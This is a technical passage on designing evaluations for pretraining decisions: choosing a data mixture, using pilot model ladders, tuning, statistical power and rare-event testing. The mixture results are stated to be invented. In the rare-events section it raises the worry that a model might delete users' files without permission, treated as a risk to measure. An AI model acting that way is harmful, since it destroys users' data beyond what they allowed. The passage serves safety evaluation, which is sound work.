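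thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, connects Amodei's approach to a belief that careful operation and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. For a company with that belief, it makes sense to ask whether its safeguards are ready before asking how far a curve has moved. The two questions are related, though, because safeguards take time to build. At OpenAI's recent rate, loss falls by about 0.018 in six weeks, nearly the whole width of Pachocki's window. A company that began its security work only on reaching 0.70 could be close to 0.68 before it finished, unless it stopped training in the meantime.

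Outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day pretraining begins, though a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A shared loss limit would also be hard to check if each company measured and reported its own values. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators, who are outside auditors with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could in principle inspect the loss records and test unreleased models themselves.

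## Designing an evaluation for a training decision

A developer can plan for most of the errors described so far before it trains the first small model. Suppose it intends to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 3.2 trillion tokens and has to choose between two data mixtures. Mixture A, its current one, is 10% mathematics and code, and mixture B is 25%. The rest of each is general web text.

The results for A and B below are invented, but the costs are based on a real project. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at 1,960 tokens per second on each H100 chip, and used an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. At that speed and price, the planned run would take about 454,000 chip-hours and cost about $907,000.

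### The decision and the smallest difference that matters

The company first writes down the options and the smallest difference that would change its choice. To set that difference, it estimates how much one point on the target tests is worth in dollars. If its earlier models gained 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, one point is worth about 26% more compute (10^0.1 = 1.26), or about $235,000. The two mixtures cost the same to prepare, so the company will choose the one with the better forecast, and it won't pay for tests that can detect leads of less than 1 point. If the extra text in B cost $470,000 to license, B would have to lead by about 1.8 points to justify the cost.

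Other training decisions need different evidence.

| Decision | Evidence needed | Error most likely to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | Rankings at several sizes on task-based proxies, then a check after post-training | The ranking changes with scale or with the number of repeats |
| Architecture or optimizer | Loss at several well-tuned sizes, with the data held fixed | One design is better tuned than the other |
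| Model size and token count | A fitted loss law and a forecast of inference compute | Mistakes that affect small models most and so change the slope |
| RL budget | RL runs on the intended base model that have begun to level off | A performance ceiling estimated from the early part of the curve |
| Base checkpoint for post-training | pass@k on the RL problems, and RL on a few candidates | Picking the highest score before RL |
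| Continue or stop a run | Averaged checkpoints compared with a forecast made beforehand | Mistaking noise or a high learning rate for a lack of progress |
| Pause at a capability threshold | The level after post-training at large inference budgets, and evidence about safeguards | Weak elicitation that understates capability |

### Finding a candidate and building the ladder

To find their equivalent of mixture B, Ettinger and colleagues trained a swarm of 30-million-parameter models, each on 3 billion tokens from a different random mixture. Their rule of thumb was to train five models per category of data. For each task, they fitted a regression that predicts bits-per-byte from the mixture's proportions, then searched for the proportions with the best predicted average across tasks. With 24 categories, a swarm has about 120 models and uses about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a ninth of the compute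 needed to train one 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens.

They then trained 1-billion-parameter models on the optimized web mixture and on the natural distribution of the same text. The optimized mixture improved bits-per-byte by 0.056 on average and by up to 0.209 on a single task. It did worse on 13 of the 54 tasks, though never by more than 0.035. A better average can hide such losses, so the company should also list any tasks on which B must not do worse than A.

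Next the company chooses pilot models with 125 million, 500 million and 2 billion parameters, because Lourie and colleagues expect a few well-separated sizes to be far more informative than many similar ones. It trains every model on 100 tokens per parameter, so each step up in size multiplies compute by 16.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12.5 billion | $14 |
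| 500 million | 50 billion | $220 |
| 2 billion | 200 billion | $3,500 |
| 8 billion (optional) | 800 billion | $57,000 |
| 32 billion (target) | 3.2 trillion | $907,000 |

These costs don't account for small models using the chips less efficiently than large ones, so the smallest runs would cost somewhat more.

Apart from the mixture, the two recipes should be the same at every size, including the tokenizer, the architecture and the number of passes over each text, which is easy to overlook. At full scale, B needs 800 billion tokens of mathematics and code. If the company has only 200 billion, the large model will train on each text four times, but a 125-million-parameter model needs only about 3 billion tokens and would not repeat any. The company can reproduce the repetition by drawing the small model's mathematics and code from a random subset of 0.8 billion tokens. Wang and Kanamori's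 reversal between eight and sixteen passes is a reason to match the repetition at every size.

### Tuning at each size

The best learning rate can depend on the data, so the company tunes A and B separately. Lourie and colleagues calculated how the number of tuning runs needed grows with the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter. If 100 random configurations are enough to get acceptably close to the optimum when two hyperparameters matter, about 14 are enough when one does and about 860 when three do. The calculation ignores random noise.

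They also derived how to divide a tuning budget among sizes. Their example has four sizes, each run uses four times as much compute as a run at the next size down, and the target is one step above the largest. The largest size gets about 20% fewer runs than the one below it, but about three times as much total compute. They have not yet tested this method in practice.

For its own ladder, the company might try 128 configurations per mixture at 125 million parameters, 32 at 500 million and 4 at 2 billion. This would cost about $46,000, or 5% of the cost of the planned run. Most of the money would go to the eight largest runs, so spending less on the smallest models would barely reduce the total.

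### From a continuous proxy to a forecast

The smallest models solve almost none of the target problems, so the company measures bits-per-byte on worked solutions. It trains three seeds per mixture at each size with the tuned settings, which costs about another $23,000. B's bits-per-byte is lower by 0.030 at 125 million parameters, 0.024 at 500 million and 0.018 at 2 billion.

Before using the trend, the company checks whether the leads at the two smaller pilot sizes predict the lead at the largest. A straight line through the first two leads predicts 0.018, which matches the measurement. This check is weak because, if each lead has a standard error of 0.002, only a miss of about 0.010 or more would stand out from the noise.

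B's lead shrinks by 0.006 with each step, and the target is two steps above the largest pilot models, so the forecast lead at the target size is 0.006. Suppose that, judging by the company's earlier models, this lead is worth about 1 point. B is then the better choice, but by no more than the smallest difference that matters.

The company should check the conversion to points separately, because models trained on A and B could have different accuracy even at the same bits-per-byte on worked solutions. It should compare them at 2 billion parameters on problems that both can sometimes solve. If their accuracy differs at the same bits-per-byte, each mixture needs its own conversion.

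### How many test questions

The company also needs enough questions to measure accuracy. Suppose two models score near 50% and answer separate samples of n questions. Each answer, scored 0 or 1, has a variance of 0.25, so the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(0.5/n). The company wants an 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point lead at the 5% significance level. The lead must then equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which gives

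n = 2.8² × 0.5 / 0.01² = 39,200 questions per model.

Giving both models the same questions reduces this number because the questions on which both are right or both are wrong cancel out. Suppose only B is right on 5.5% of the questions and only A is right on 4.5%. B leads by 1 point, and the models disagree in correctness on 10% of the questions. The variance per question is then about 0.10 instead of 0.5, so

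n = 2.8² × 0.10 / 0.01² = 7,840 shared questions.

A company that simply picks the higher-scoring model needs fewer questions. To have a 95% chance of picking the better of two models that differ by 1 point, it needs about 2,700 questions if both models answer the same ones, or about 13,500 per model if each answers a separate sample.

### Repeated runs

These numbers apply to two particular models, but the company is choosing between mixtures, and another run on the same mixture would give a slightly different model. More questions can't reduce this variation. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, then with one run per mixture and 7,840 shared questions, the chance of detecting one mixture's 1-point lead over the other is only about 13%. Unlimited questions would raise it to about 14%.

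If r is the number of runs per mixture, s is the standard deviation between runs, and d is the share of questions on which the models disagree, the squared standard error is approximately

2s²/r + d/n.

To reach 80% power, the company can trade questions against runs.

| Shared questions | Runs needed per mixture |
|---|---|
| 7,840 | no number is enough |
| 15,680 | about 20 |
| 31,360 | about 13 |
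| Unlimited | about 10 |

The first row is impossible because the questions alone use up the whole error allowance. Ten or more runs per mixture are affordable at 125 million parameters, but not at 32 billion. The company will have only one full-size run. That run's score will also vary by chance, so the company's forecast needs a range wide enough to include this variation.

### Whether another rung is worth its price

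B's forecast lead of 0.006 is a weighted sum of the three measured leads, with weights of −1.17, 0.33 and 1.83. With a standard error of 0.002 for each measurement, the forecast has a standard error of 0.0044. If B's true lead is 0.006, the forecast will rank the wrong mixture first about 8.6% of the time.

Adding the 8-billion-parameter size would change the weights to −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and reduce the standard error of the forecast to 0.0024. The chance of a wrong choice would fall to about 0.7%. But running three seeds per mixture at that size would cost about $340,000, more than the $235,000 that a wrong choice costs. The extra size would pay for itself only if a point were worth at least about $4.3 million, which it could be if the company also planned to use the mixture for much larger models.

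Adding runs at the smallest size is a far better use of money. Going from 3 to 12 seeds per mixture at 125 million parameters costs about $250 and reduces the chance of a wrong choice to 6.2%. At $235,000 per mistake, the expected saving is about $5,600. Extra runs at 500 million parameters help much less because that measurement has a small weight.

All these calculations assume that the lead keeps changing along a straight line. A larger model could reveal a bend that no number of small runs would show. If the company has a specific reason to expect a bend, such as the heavy repetition in B, it might train one pair of 8-billion-parameter models for about $113,000. This could still be worthwhile if it suspects B will do several points worse than forecast.

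### Checking after post-training

The forecast so far covers only base models, so the company puts the 2-billion-parameter models through the same fine-tuning and RL, along with one checkpoint from halfway through each mixture's training. The halfway checkpoints show whether more pretraining changes how much each mixture gains from post-training.

Ettinger and colleagues did something similar for Olmo 3's midtraining data. To test a new dataset, they usually continued training a model on 5 billion tokens of it and 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared the result with training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone, which separates the benefit of the dataset from that of further training. But for the mathematics datasets, they reported gains over the model before the extra training, so those gains include both benefits. They then combined promising datasets into full 100-billion-token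 candidates, and fine-tuned the resulting models to check that the gains carried over. They ran five main rounds of these tests.

The company tests the post-trained models at several inference budgets. Suppose it finds these leads for B:

| Tokens per answer | B's lead in points |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.5 |
| 8,000 | 1.0 |
| 64,000 | 2.0 |

If 70% of the company's requests use the smallest budget, 20% the middle one and 10% the largest, B's average lead is only 0.05 points. With shares of 30%, 40% and 30%, the lead is 0.85 points. The choice of pretraining data therefore depends on the product. Developers may also plan several products from one base model. Ettinger and colleagues released one version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length and another that answers briefly. A company with similar plans should post-train its pilot models both ways.

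### Checking against real tasks

Finally, the company needs tasks that resemble what its users will ask. If it already has users, it can sample their requests. Otherwise, people who know the work can help write the tasks. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (Truong, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this, developed with an organisation of school social workers, who use chatbots to prepare questions for teachers.

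The experts fill in a template that states who uses the model, what a good answer involves, what every request contains and what varies between requests. A language model then writes test requests from the template and a few real examples. Truong and colleagues judge the resulting set on four criteria:

- Coverage is the share of expected situations with enough examples.
- Diversity measures how much the content varies.
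- Content realism measures how closely the situations resemble those in the real examples.
- Stylistic realism does the same for wording, tone and length.

Six social workers compared the template-based requests with requests that a language model had written from a short description and the same kind of examples, and consistently found the template-based ones more realistic. The study is small, and a set of requests can score well on realism by resembling unrepresentative examples. The study also tests only the quality of the requests, so the company still needs a reliable way to grade the answers.

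Such tests are usually too small to confirm a 1-point lead. With 200 shared requests and 10% disagreement, the smallest lead the company can detect with 80% power is about 6 points. If B does much worse on the real tasks than on the benchmark, the company should find out why before going further. The company can learn very little from a small difference in either direction.

### Rare events

Some outcomes matter even if they almost never happen. Because B contains more code, the company may worry that its model will delete users' files without permission. If this happens at rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 200,000, the company therefore needs about 600,000 trials with no cases.

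A safe model can easily fail this test. If the true rate is 1 in 400,000, half the limit, the chance of seeing no cases in 600,000 trials is only 22%. To have an 80% chance of passing, a model would need a true rate of about 1 in 2.7 million. The company could allow one case, but it would then need about 950,000 trials for the same bound.

Comparing two mixtures takes even more trials. The company needs about 4.7 million per model to detect, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, that B doubles the rate from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 100,000.

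The trials also have to be independent. If the company draws 100 answers to each of 6,000 prompts, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.05, the 600,000 answers carry about as much information as 100,000 independent ones. A grader that misses a fifth of the cases also raises the bound by a quarter, and one that wrongly flags 1 answer in 10,000 produces about 60 false alarms for people to review.

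Targeted testing can reduce the number of trials. If all the deletions happen in the 1% of sessions in which users ask the model to tidy up a folder, an overall rate of 1 in 200,000 means a rate of 1 in 2,000 in those sessions. About 6,000 trials of that kind are then enough to establish the bound. However, these trials don't cover the other 99% of sessions, so the bound on the overall rate depends on the company's assumption about where the risk lies.

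### Recording and scoring the forecast

Before the large run starts, the company records and dates its forecast. The record should include both recipes, the exact tests and prompts, the inference budgets, the scoring rule, a range for each score, and the result that would count as a failure. Without this record, the company could later pick the benchmark that makes the forecast look best.

Suppose the company chooses B and forecasts a score of 62, with an 80% range of 59 to 65. The finished model scores 60.8. The forecast of B's score was reasonable, but the company still doesn't know whether A would have done better. To test its rankings, it could occasionally train a rejected recipe at an intermediate size. One such run at 8 billion parameters costs about 6% as much as the large run.

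A single result is also too little to judge the ranges by. Over ten large runs, about eight results should fall inside their 80% ranges. If five or fewer do, the ranges are probably too narrow, since this would happen only about 3% of the time with well-calibrated ranges.

There are few public examples of a company fixing a forecast before it knew the outcome. OpenAI published its forecast of GPT-4's programming scores together with the result, so readers have to trust the company's account of its prediction. It forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour only after training the model, and the formulas that Ruan and colleagues published in advance also need scores from a finished model. None of these forecasts predicted which of two training recipes would perform better at full scale.

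### What outsiders can do with open checkpoints

Outside researchers can test parts of this procedure on open models. Pythia models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The Olmo 3 release includes all the intermediate checkpoints, training data, code and training logs, along with a 150-billion-token sample of the pretraining mixture, enough to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 tokens per parameter. Ettinger and colleagues list Apertus and Stanford's Marin among the other releases that provide their training data.

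With such a suite, outsiders can fit a curve to the scores of early checkpoints and predict those of later ones, measure how much a benchmark fluctuates, or post-train several checkpoints to see how the performance they can reach changes over the run. They need to be careful with checkpoints from the middle of a run, because a high learning rate lowers the scores. At 7 billion parameters, Ettinger and colleagues corrected for this by briefly continuing training from a checkpoint while reducing the learning rate to zero. At 32 billion this took too much compute, so they averaged the weights of four checkpoints taken 1,000 steps apart. Outsiders can also average checkpoints, which takes almost no compute.

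The published scores also allow a simple backtest across developers. Ettinger and colleagues evaluated five fully open model families (Olmo 3, its predecessor OLMo 2, Marin, Apertus and Gaperon) at two sizes each. The smaller models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and the larger ones 24 to 70 billion. For each group of tests, the table shows how many of the ten pairs of families ranked in the same order at both sizes.

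| Group of tests | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10 |
| Code | 9 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 8 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 9 |
| Other question answering | 10 |

Of the 50 pairs, 46 kept their order. When the smaller models differed by 2 points or more, 41 of 42 pairs did, but when they differed by less, only 5 of 8 did. A developer choosing between two similar mixtures usually faces a gap of less than 2 points. The comparison is rough, because the families differ in much more than their data, the larger models are not all the same size, and the groups of tests overlap in what they measure. It also leaves out recipes that the developers rejected. Most open releases don't include these, and DataDecide, which does, only goes up to 1 billion parameters.

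### Ranking by predictive validity

Researchers have also proposed judging evaluations by how well they predict later results. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) argues that leaderboards should rank AI agents by predictive validity, which it defines as the correlation between rankings on the test and rankings outside it. Its main evidence comes from a 149-team competition whose organisers could compare public rankings with rankings on hidden tasks. The correlation was 0.69 for the 20 teams compared on planning and −0.13 for the 13 compared on execution. The execution result is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.45.

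They propose three checks of increasing difficulty. The first holds back a random part of a benchmark. The second ranks agents on some types of equipment, such as chillers, and tests them on another, such as hydraulic pumps. The third rewords the tasks, renames machines or adds irrelevant details. Passing the first check means little, because the part held back is so similar to the rest.

For the ranking itself, they suggest a score for each configuration c:

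PV(c) = α × mean − β × instability − γ × spread

The mean is the average score on the test, the instability is how much the configuration's rank varies across the three checks, and the spread is the interquartile range of its scores on individual tasks. The weights α, β and γ would be chosen so that the ranking predicts results outside the test as well as possible.

The general idea suits training decisions well because decision accuracy already measures predictive validity, with the large-scale ranking as the outside result. But the proposed formula's penalty depends on the interquartile range. If tasks are scored only as right or wrong, that range is 1 for a model that solves 70% of them and 0 for one that solves 80%, so the penalty disappears abruptly as the model passes 75%. With only a few configurations, the fitted weights could also reflect chance. Patel and colleagues haven't settled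 on the formula or tested it, and they have no data linking their rankings to outcomes in real use. Until someone does that work, a developer would do better to report decision accuracy on past choices, with the average score and its stability as separate numbers.

### Predicting scores from fewer tests

Another proposal would reduce the number of tests a developer has to run. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which cover 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They found that two numbers per model account for most of the differences in scores. Their method, BenchPress, converts each score q to ln(q/(1 − q)), estimates two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark, and uses them to fill in the missing scores.

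The median error in predicting hidden scores was 4.6 points. It fell to 3.9 points with five well-chosen benchmarks as input, and was 4.55 with five less expensive ones. In a stricter test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for 27 models using only data from before each model's release. With five known scores per model, the median error was 4.8 points, so the method also works reasonably well on new models. They warn that public scores come from different test setups, and note that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails.

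Errors of this size are acceptable for roughly profiling a finished model or deciding which expensive tests to run next. They are much too large for choosing between A and B, which differ by about 1 point. The errors for two similar models might partly cancel, but the published results don't measure this. BenchPress's completed score table preserved 92.1% of pairwise rankings, but only when Zeng and Papailiopoulos allowed a five-point margin on the true scores.

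The method would also help little with the pilot models, because small base models probably score near chance on most of the five input benchmarks, which include graduate-level science questions and competitive programming. And it learns the usual relations between scores from existing models, so if B improved mathematics at the expense of general knowledge, a prediction based mainly on mathematics scores could miss the loss.
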